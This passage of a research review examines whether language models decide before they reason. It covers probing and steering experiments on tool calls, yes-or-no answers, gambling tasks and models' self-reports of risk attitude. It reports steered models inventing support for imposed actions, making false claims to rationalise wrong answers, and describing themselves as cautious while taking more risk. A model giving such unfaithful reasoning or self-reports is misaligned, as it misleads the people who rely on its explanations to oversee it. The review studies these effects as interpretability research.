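| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

A similarly large push along an unrelated direction, taken from a task about true and false statements, changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the direction of the push.

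The written reasoning often supported the imposed action. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that this function could not play music and told the user so. With steering, it again noted that the function only adjusted the volume, but then supposed that the request might call for this and set the volume to 100.

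Two other language models, acting as judges, compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the runs in which steering had caused a call. In 156 of these, the steered model had either invented support for the call, such as a default value or something the user supposedly wanted, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

The judges agreed on 88 of the prevented calls and found invented support in only four of them. More often the reasoning hesitated at length, wavered, or argued fluently against calling. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, the steered model generated almost three times as much text as before, questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, and requested more details. Justifying an unnecessary tool call may require an invented fact, but there is nearly always some doubt to raise about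 a reasonable one.

### When the push acts

The steering results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model's state before reasoning does. The researchers applied the steering while the model processed the prompt and then at every token it wrote, so it could have affected each sentence of the reasoning and the final decision directly. If the direction represents something like "a tool would be relevant here", adding it throughout would cause more tool calls even if the model normally decided while writing.

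Steering changed Qwen3-4B's decision more often with reasoning on than off in nearly every comparison, which suggests that the reasoning text contributes to the decision. If steering simply replaced a finished decision, reasoning should make little difference, or should reduce the effect by giving the model a chance to detect that no tool fits. Small shifts in many sentences may have added up, as with the hidden hints that nudge a chain of thought. The difference may also arise because longer responses give steering more tokens to act on, or because the steering direction came from runs with reasoning and works better in that mode.

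A cleaner experiment would steer the model only at the last token before the reasoning, then let it write without further steering. If decisions still changed, the early state would have caused the change, though perhaps through the text. The experimenter could then give that text to an unsteered copy of the model to see how much of the effect comes from the text.

### Predictable answers that models give up

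*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* covers five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none specially trained to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions after the words "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the final colon. The researchers randomised which answer was option A, so the probe had to predict the answer rather than its letter.

Scores were between 0.988 and 1.000 for spotting anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, but between 0.688 and 0.878 for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Reasoning helped most on the logic questions, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On anachronisms, it raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.8%. The models' answers were thus easiest to predict on the task where they least needed to reason. These scores also lack a comparison with the prompt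 text, and a word like "iPhone" in a sentence about the Second World War strongly suggests the answer.

The anachronism questions also show that a model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still change when the text argues against it. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had a score of 1.000. Replacing the model's reasoning with dots changed only 6% of its answers, so it could evidently answer without writing any reasoning. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer, the model switched in 78% of cases. The other four models switched in 52% to 78%.

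Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally large pushes at right angles to it. But at high strength, the pushes at right angles often changed close to half the answers, which is what one would expect from a model too disrupted to do more than guess between yes and no.

A language model then judged the reasoning in runs where steering had produced a wrong answer. Some of this reasoning fits the idea of rationalisation well. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, produced the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. But in a random sample of 200 wrong-answer runs, only 47 contained false claims that led logically to the wrong answer. In another 40, the claims were true but the conclusion did not follow. For example, one model's reasoning stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, but the model then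 rejected the statement that they were. In 108, the claims were false and the conclusion did not follow. The judge classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong.

The researchers argue that cases like the limes show the answer bypassing the written reasoning. But they applied the steering to every token after the prompt, including the one that gives the answer, so it may have biased that token directly. They acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changed an early decision.

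They also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its early probe scores were considerably lower than the chat models' on every task except anachronisms, where they exceeded 0.9. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason makes its final answer depend more on the text it writes. The steering method may also explain the weak effect. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The tool-call researchers left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

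### A decision that shows only at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found almost no sign of an early decision in Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model. The model followed group conversations and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, while a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt scored 0.631. The probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end.

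Stricter controls may explain part of the contrast with the tool-call results. Many of the conversations where the assistant should stay silent came from a different source than those where it should speak, so a probe trained on all of them could learn to recognise the source. Mendi and Bent therefore compared conversations of the same type, which brought the early score down close to the text-only classifier's. They also chose layers using only the training data.

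The researchers' probe could detect an early decision when there was one. On a copy of the model that they had trained to decide immediately, without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text alone.

The activations before the reasoning did contain information about the conversation. Each conversation lacked one of five types of thing the assistant could supply, such as a definition, a source or the correction of an error. A probe trained to identify the missing type was right about half the time before the reasoning and about a third of the time at its end, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model apparently registered what kind of situation it was in before it worked out what to do. Similarly, a model that has just read about a gamble could represent its odds and payoffs without having made a choice.

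The evidence is limited to 196 examples and a few points in the reasoning, and it depends on the format. Mendi and Bent used three-line extracts for the main analysis. With full conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond what the text alone provided, but it was much weaker than the signal at the end.

### Probes that read the next word

A score near 1 at the end of the reasoning may arise because the model is about to write its answer, when its activations have to contain what it needs to produce the next word. Such a score therefore does not show that the model decided at that moment. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used invented puzzles with several candidate answers to separate information about what the model will say next from information about its final answer. They took activations from the token just before the reasoning first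 named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to identify the candidate the model would name next and another to identify its final answer.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer. The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B named the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is no better than chance. It was right 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% one token before.

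Han and colleagues tested whether the second probe was too weak by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength. But they could test only the form of signal they had added, and the model may represent its answer in a different form.

In an exploratory test, researchers took Qwen3.5-4B's activations from just before it named one candidate and used them to replace its activations just before it named another. The model then named the first candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. An intervention can therefore control the model's next word with almost no effect on its decision.

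This matters most for probes placed just before an answer, including Mendi and Bent's at the end of the reasoning and the one for the copy that decided immediately. It is less likely to explain the high early scores on tool calls, because the next words there are the start of the reasoning, typically something like "The user said", and not the decision.

A probe can pick up a model's final answer rather than just its next word. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, with a different kind of probe that could draw on all of the preceding text. They used one probe to predict the next option the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. Where that next option was not the final answer, the next-option probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the final-answer probe beat it by 63. The final answer could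 be predicted even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not just predicting the correct answer.

Han and colleagues could not establish why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the type of probe and its position had all changed. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles.

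### Why the results differ

| Decision | Models | AUC before reasoning | AUC from prompt text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not (*Therefore I am. I Think*) | Two reasoning models | Above 0.90 | Not reported |
| Spot an anachronism (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) | Five chat models | 0.99–1.00 | Not reported |
| Judge a logical conclusion (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) | Five chat models | 0.69–0.88 | Not reported |
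| Speak or stay silent (Mendi and Bent) | One reasoning model | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The best-supported explanation is that a decision can be read early when the model can make it without writing out its reasoning. The same five chat models scored high on anachronisms and lower on logic. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could not decide sensibly when to speak, and it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance when it answered directly but reached 51% after reasoning. Recognising that a weather function suits a question about the weather is presumably easier.

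Training to reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the two models with high early scores on tool calls were reasoning models. GPT-OSS 20B's tool decisions were strongly readable before it reasoned, but most of its answers to the yes-or-no questions were much less readable, so the type of decision evidently matters within a single model.

Without the missing comparisons, it is harder to assess how well the decision can be predicted from the prompt alone. If a text-only classifier reached 0.90 on the tool requests, the early probes there would add little, but if it reached only 0.63, they would be strong evidence that the model had computed something before writing. An early probe is also less able to predict the decision if the model often changes it when the same prompt is repeated.

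For gambles, these explanations suggest that early scores should be high when one option is far better and lower near the switching point, where the model may choose differently from run to run and its reasoning can affect the choice more.

### What comes closest for gambles

No published study appears to have trained a probe on activations from before a model reasons about a gamble and tested it on the choice that followed. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It offered Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, either 50 game tokens for certain or a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. A probe on activations at the end of the prompt predicted choices with 82% accuracy, in a test that also included offers to split money. The study was not designed to test whether the model chooses before it writes its reasoning. The model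 began to gamble once the prize reached about 125 game tokens, so a rule based only on prize size would probably have predicted the lottery choices at least as well.

Other studies record activations at different points or rule out reasoning altogether. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts choices from the last five tokens of the reasoning. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers choices in two-player games, and its only GPT-OSS activations were recorded after the reasoning. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) collects activations about gambles using a prompt that tells the model not to explain itself. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* relates activations at the moment of decision to betting behaviour such as chasing losses.

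A gamble experiment would need a stronger baseline than a word-counting classifier, because the choice depends on numbers. The baseline should receive the odds, the payoffs, the difference in expected value and the order of the options. If the probe still predicted the model's choice better than this baseline, the activations would contain information about the choice beyond these features of the offer.

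There is already some evidence about steering from gambles. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B choose between a sure amount and a lottery while they added directions for emotions such as fear to its activations. They usually steered every token the model wrote. When they steered only the reasoning and not the final answer, the model's risky choices shifted by roughly as much as when they steered every token. They infer that a substantial part of the effect passes through the reasoning.

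This was an initial comparison at one fairly high strength, and the directions represented emotions rather than an upcoming choice. The answer could draw on both the words of the reasoning and the altered activations at those tokens.

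## How models represent risk internally

Fear changes how a model gambles, but researchers can also use the model's own choices to look for a more general readiness to take risks. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* describes an attempt with Gemma-2-9B. The researchers estimated how strongly the model's choices favoured each of a wide range of gambles, and looked for a pattern in its activations that rose and fell with those estimates. They then added the pattern to the activations to see whether the model's choices changed.

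### Turning choices into a steering direction

Every gamble in the first stage could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the odds varied. The model chose between two gambles, a program replaced the rejected one with a new random gamble, and the model chose again. It made 3,000 choices this way, with no record of the earlier ones. A gamble that the model likes survives more of these contests, so the survivors cluster where its preference is strongest. They give a fair estimate of preference if the model's choices follow the rule

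P(switch) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(current))

where π is the strength of the model's preference for a gamble. If the new gamble's strength is three times that of the current one, the model should switch 75% of the time. Psychologists have used the same procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to measure people's preferences. The researchers argue that the rule resembles standard theories of choice, but they did not test whether Gemma follows it.

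In the second stage, the model saw each gamble alone and gave one word for how appealing it was, while the researchers saved its activations. They then fitted a lasso regression, which looks for weights w that turn the activations x for a gamble into its estimated preference strength y. It minimises

Σ (y − w·x − b)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where b is a constant. The first term penalises prediction errors. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so that the prediction relies on relatively few of the activations. The fitted weights, scaled to a standard length, are the steering direction.

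The researchers built two other directions for comparison. For the first, they used the same regression but replaced the preference strengths with prices, asking the model how much of a $100 stake it would pay to play each gamble. They built the second from words alone, by taking the model's average activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and subtracting its average for words such as "safety" and "guarantee".

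The researchers tested all three directions on four well-known choices. Two involved gains: an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5. The other two used the same amounts as losses. Both directions built by regression made the model gamble more when added and less when subtracted. The direction built from words had little effect. The researchers plotted the sizes of these shifts but did not report them as numbers.

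This is good evidence that something in the activations can change a model's risky choices, but the comparison favours the method. For each direction, the researchers reported results from the layer where steering worked best on those same four choices, and they did not compare them with equally large random pushes. The best layers were also very close to the output, where a push might just favour one answer letter over the other (in the sample prompt, the gamble is option A). A replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B was uninformative because that model always chose the gamble and steering hardly changed this.

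It is also unclear what the direction represents. Even a risk-neutral chooser prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, so a direction that tracks the model's preference between gambles may represent expected value instead of an attitude to risk. Adding it could make the model rate any gamble more highly.

Steering the last layer also changed what the model wrote about everyday conduct. When completing a sentence about stealing a cable television connection, the model called this "not ethical" if steered towards caution and "a slightly more minor offense" than other theft if steered towards risk. But the model wrote no reasons when it chose between gambles, so the study cannot show whether steering would also change the reasons it gives for those choices. The method may also work better on some models than others. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*,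 steering towards caution worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

### A slot machine that loses ten cents on the dollar

The NeurIPS 2026 version of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* covers both behaviour and activations. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 each started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10). Stopping at once had the highest expected value.

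Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose bets between $5 and $100. The researchers also varied the prompt with five optional additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at hidden patterns, the payout and the odds.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing its bets |
|---|---|---|
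| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The fixed bets made bankruptcy difficult because a player with $100 needs at least ten $10 bets to lose it all, but the average fixed-bet game lasted only 1.8 to 9.0 rounds, depending on the model. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison on three of the models, in which one group had to bet the maximum every round and the other could bet any amount up to it. The group that could choose still went bankrupt more often at each of four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average.

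A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separated the freedom to pick a bet from the freedom to change it.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet of up to $100 each round | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

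The model went bankrupt most often under the rules where its average bet was smallest, because it kept playing. After a first loss, it bet again in 18% of games with the fixed $70 bet and in every game where it could change the amount. Being able to bet less may have made it easier to continue.

The researchers measure loss chasing by the rise in the bet as a share of the balance. After a single loss, this rise was 58% with free betting and 10% with fixed betting. As they acknowledge, the share can rise without any increase in the bet, so it does not quite measure whether a model raises its bets to win back losses. A model that bets $25 of its $100, loses, and bets $25 again has gone from 25% to 33%.

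In a second game, the investment task, the model could take its money and leave or pick one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, these paid 1.8 times the investment 50% of the time, 3.6 times 25% of the time, or 9 times 10% of the time. All three lose 10% on average, so a preference among them can only reflect an attitude to variance. Across the six models, telling a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and choices of the riskiest gamble from about 26–32% to 38–42%. The increase in bankruptcies was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but close to zero for Gemma. Telling a model to maximise its reward had no clear effect on bankruptcies.

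### What the models wrote while they lost

The reasoning in the riskier games often contained the language of problem gambling. After three losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote of signs of "a potential cold streak", although each spin was independent. In the investment task, it wrote that it needed to win $34 more to reach its goal of at least $100. GPT-4o-mini cited a balance of $200 as a reason to aim for $500.

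The researchers searched all the slot-machine reasoning for words such as "recover" and "win back". In decisions made after a loss, these words were 5 to 18 points more common with free betting in five of the six models. Talk of patterns rose in four models and fell in two. The search counts words without checking whether the model endorses the idea, and the researchers did not validate it against human readers. In one of their examples of loss recovery, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to raise its bet after three losses but warns that doing so could use up its money.

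The search also cannot show that these thoughts caused the bets, since a recent loss can influence both the text and the next bet. To test for causation, an experimenter would have to edit or resample the sentences about recovery, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences about self-preservation, and see whether the bets changed.

Four models, analysed separately, each went bankrupt at least as often when the prompt stated both the chance of winning and the payout as when it didn't. Those two figures are all a model needs to calculate the ten-cent expected loss. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt 79% of the time when given both figures, compared with 70% under other prompts. But prompts with both figures also tended to contain more of the other additions, and bankruptcies rose with the number of additions. Among prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage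 points lower when the prompt included both figures.

Even that comparison is confounded. A prompt whose only two additions are the odds and the payout cannot also include the instructions to set a target or to maximise reward, which tended to raise risk. Seven of the nine other pairs include at least one of those instructions. Stating the odds may therefore have reduced risk, or the difference may come only from leaving out those instructions.

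The researchers also gave five models a stronger instruction to maximise expected value, explaining that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice by that standard. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. When the models could choose their own bets, up to $70, bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% of games for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's result suggests that even a sound argument against gambling may have limited influence on what a model does, although this argument came from the prompt and not from the model's own reasoning.

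### Reading the next bet from the activations

The researchers then recorded the activations of Gemma and Llama at each decision and tried to predict how boldly the model would bet. They did not use the activations directly. They first passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. A typical one computes

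f = ReLU(E·x + c)

x ≈ D·f + d

where x is the list of activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of learned weights, and c and d are learned constants. The result f is a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Training rewards the network for reconstructing x accurately while using few features. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, given by a column of D, and researchers hope that many features will correspond to recognisable ideas. The dictionaries here had 131,072 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama.

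Betting aggression is the bet divided by the balance, so a $20 bet from a balance of $80 scores 0.25. The score tends to rise as money runs out, so a readout could predict it well just by detecting the balance. To prevent this, the researchers first predicted the score from the balance and the round number, then subtracted this prediction from the actual score to measure how bold each bet was for its situation. They selected the 200 features that best tracked this measure and combined them with ridge regression, which shrinks large weights without setting them to zero. They tested the readout on games they had not used for training.

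Success is measured by the explained variance

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the actual remainder, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. On the slot machine, R² was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.109 for Llama. On the investment task it was 0.203 and 0.268, and on a third game, a roulette-like wheel with hidden odds, it was about 0.07 for both.

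These values are small, since even an R² of 0.167 corresponds to a reduction of only about 9% in the typical error. One reason is that the researchers had already removed the part of betting that follows from the balance and the round, which is probably the easiest part to predict. They also used only 200 features, and a sparse autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations. Chance may account for some of the rest, since a model can bet differently on the same prompt. The researchers call the readouts weak monitoring signals.

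The activations contained some information that the record of the game did not. For Gemma on the slot machine, R² was 0.140 using basic facts about the game, 0.167 using the autoencoder features and 0.205 using both. But when the researchers used a fuller record with 65 variables and kept similar game states together in testing, the features added only 0.002 to R². The raw activations still added 0.059, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some useful information.

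### A direction that predicts bets and one that changes them

If the readout captured what sets the bet, pushing the activations along its direction should change the bet. The researchers converted the 200 weighted features back into a direction in the activations and compared it with a second direction built directly from behaviour. To build the second, they averaged the activations from the quarter of rounds where bets were boldest given the balance and round number, then subtracted the average from the most cautious quarter. A third direction tracked the balance.

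They added each direction across six layers, with one unit of dose equal to 3% of the typical size of the activations. They also ran the reverse test, removing a direction u of length 1 from the activations h:

h ← h − (h·u)u

This removes the activations' component along that direction and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. The table shows changes in the bet as a share of the balance.

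| Direction | Adding one unit, Gemma | Removing it, Gemma | Removing it, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the model's own bets | +4.6 points | −3.7 points | −5.2 points |
| From the sparse-feature readout | +0.8 points | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Tracking the balance | +0.7 points | +4.6 points | −0.6 points |

When Gemma had a balance of $100, adding one unit of the direction built from its own bets raised its bet by about $4.60. This effect was well outside the range produced by random directions, while the effect of the readout direction, which reads risk, was well inside it. In Llama, the direction built from its own bets also had more effect than random directions at the strongest dose, and the small drop after removing the readout direction could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the readout direction differs from the one that sets the bet.

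A direction in the activations can predict a model's betting well but work poorly for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations is the model's boldness plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best predictor subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But bold and cautious rounds differ on average only in the first number, so pushing the activations along the predictor's direction also changes the second, which has nothing to do with betting. With thousands of numbers, these noise corrections could make up most of the push.

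But the study's follow-up shows that this conclusion is too broad. When the researchers fitted the readout to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, its direction changed the bets, which rose from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at a dose of 3. They did not compare it with random directions in that test, but per unit its effect was about 70% as large as the effect of the direction built from the model's bets. They attribute the original failure to the sparse features. The directions that worked in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* also came from regressions on raw activations. So a direction that predicts risky behaviour can sometimes change it, but researchers have to test each one.

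The comparison also favours the direction built from bets, because the researchers chose the six layers where such directions had the most effect. Its effect did not always carry over to other games. The researchers predicted the results of ten transfers between games and directions in Gemma and got seven right, but the pass mark they had set was eight. In Llama, the directions built on the investment task and the wheel moved behaviour the wrong way.

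### Why a readable signal may not be a cause

Trying to make an agent safer by suppressing the sparse-feature signal that predicted large bets would have left the bets almost unchanged. The signal could still be used as a warning, but it would not explain why the model bet as it did. For the same reason, a written explanation of a choice is not necessarily true just because it matches a readable signal.

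A signal may also predict bets only because both depend on the prompt. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) found an example while testing whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes paper gains and losses from settled ones. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. A direction in the model's activations separated the two kinds of situation in 91% of held-out pairs. Each standard deviation increase in the signal for "settled" was associated with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After the researchers accounted for differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the amounts involved, the figure fell to 5 francs, which could be due to chance.

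Steering the model along this direction did not reliably change its bets either. The average bet rose slightly whether the steering was towards "settled" or towards "on paper", and the median change was zero. However, the steering may have been too weak to test whether the model's classification of a situation affects its bets. Walsh and Barkett steered only one layer at one position in the text, and in a rough check with a similar direction, steering of comparable strength raised the share of situations that the model labelled as settled only from 14% to 20%.

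Strong enough steering can produce a behaviour without working the way the model normally does, so successful steering does not establish what normally causes the behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates the internal state that a model uses when it performs a task normally. They studied steering in general, not risk. In two combinations of model and task, they replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run that naturally gave the desired answer. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations at all the remaining layers, and steering at a natural strength was similarly ineffective.

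The direction built from Gemma's bets may be a way to make the model bet more without being what usually makes it do so. The removal test is better evidence, because betting fell when the researchers removed something already present in the model. But deleting half of the direction reduced Gemma's bets as much as deleting all of it, which is hard to explain if the direction simply sets the size of the bet.

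### Would the reasons mention an induced change?

Neither of the two main studies shows whether a model's written reasons reveal how steering has changed its attitude to risk. One told the model not to explain its choices. The other collected reasoning from games without steering, but in its steering experiments it measured only behaviour, such as the size of the bets. When *Therefore I am. I Think* steered decisions about software tools, the reasoning often contained invented support for the imposed decision, so a model whose attitude to risk has been steered might also justify its choices without revealing the change.

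It is unclear what would count as an accurate reason in such a case. Suppose that steering lowers the amount at which a model values a 50% chance of $100 from $45 to $35 (invented figures). Offered $40, the steered model takes the money and writes that it prefers certainty. This is true of the steered model, even though it does not mention what made it cautious. If it instead writes that the gamble pays only $35 on average, it has made up a fact to justify its choice, because the average is $50. An experimenter could compare how often each kind of reason appears with and without steering, and use further offers to check whether a stated preference for certainty matches the amount at which the model now switches from the gamble to the sure payment.

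The closest evidence about written reasons comes from Tak and colleagues, who made Qwen3-4B fearful in two ways. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Its reasoning stayed calm and used fear as a premise. In the paper's example, the model's reasoning finds the gamble better, but the model declines because the user wants it to show fear. When the researchers instead added a direction for fear to the model's activations, it gradually became more cautious but still gambled more as the payoff improved. Its reasoning also sounded frightened, mentioning a dark sky and shaking.

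In the second case, a reader could have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have learned what it was from the text. The study does not count how often fear appeared in the reasoning as the reason for a choice, or how often the odds given there were wrong. Fear also has a distinctive vocabulary, and a direction that only made a model slightly more willing to gamble might leave no such trace in the text.

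In a later study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models and gave them questionnaires about their own risk-taking, rather than asking them to explain their choices. The researchers also recorded the models' behaviour in two games. In one, a player turns over cards for rewards at the risk of a loss. In the other, a player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

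Directions built from a model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and game. The median effect on behaviour was 42 times the standard deviation for random directions. The median effect on questionnaire answers was 1.8 times the standard deviation, within the range the researchers attribute to chance. Directions built from personality descriptions, such as that of a thrill-seeker, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations but changed behaviour in none.

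Directions built from explicit instructions, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, seemed to change both. But the researchers suspected that these directions mostly encoded a preference for large numbers, which would also lead the model to turn over more cards. After they removed that preference and other superficial cues, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed behaviour with the reverse of one that changed self-description. In 77% of these tests, the models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risk, or as bolder while taking less. The researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, with no chain of thought, and asked about risk separately from the games. Reasons that a model writes before choosing may follow its behaviour more closely than questionnaire answers do, because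 the choice can depend on those reasons.

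## Asking models about their own risk attitudes

Steering can make a model describe itself as cautious while it takes more risk. But training a model on choices between gambles can change its self-description along with its choices. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained some models to take risky options and others to take safe ones. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, in line with their training.

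The training examples covered many situations but never labelled an option as risky, so the models could not have copied a self-description from them. The models also answered without seeing any of their choices, so they could not infer their attitude from those. Training towards both risk and caution adds another control, because a model that always called itself bold would be wrong after cautious training. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two explanations remain. The models may have some access to their own tendencies, or training them to take risks may also have trained them to describe themselves as risk-takers.

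Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They asked the trained model whether it preferred risk or safety, to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and how it thought training had affected its choices between lotteries. Every answer matched the training. Accuracy was lower for other trained habits, at 85% for writing insecure code and between 56% and 66% for a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word.

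### One direction for the choice and the description

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what such training changes inside a model. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. In its simplest form, an adapter changes a layer's output to

h = Wx + c(a·x)b

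where x is the layer's input, W its original weights and c a constant, while a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the input, this adapter can only push the output along b. The adapters that Wang and colleagues trained in Gemma 3 12B could push in up to 64 directions. Yet they pushed along nearly the same line on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

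The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single steering vector trained on the choices. The model's self-reports were at least as accurate as with the adapter. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* had shown that a steering vector derived from a model's choices can change those choices, and here such a vector also changed how the model described itself.

One way to interpret the vector is to find the tokens whose scores it would raise most if the model added it just before its output. For a model trained to play safe, these included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet", which remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of caution that it uses in many tasks, and that training strengthened it. If so, the model would take the safe option and call itself cautious for the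 same reason, without examining its own behaviour.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can describe its own state correctly without introspecting. In Lindsey's example, a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the steering makes "love" the next word. The answer is true, but the model registered nothing about its own state beforehand. A one-word answer to "risk or safety?" could arise in the same way.

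Other results are also evidence against a general ability of models to know themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues' vectors made a model describe its insecure code accurately, but when the team applied the same vectors to the questions about risk, only about 10% of the answers described the model as risk-seeking. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions from choices in two games, and these changed behaviour without reliably changing questionnaire answers. A vector trained on many different scenarios may capture risk in general, while one built from a single game may capture only how to play that game.

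Models also have trouble reporting a habit that depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. It followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than Gemma without this training at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues' models had done better. An order effect is similar, since a model that gambles more when the gamble comes first is also responding to a feature of the prompt. So a model that can report "I am risk-seeking" may not be able to report "I take more risks when the gamble is listed first".

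### Reporting numerical weights

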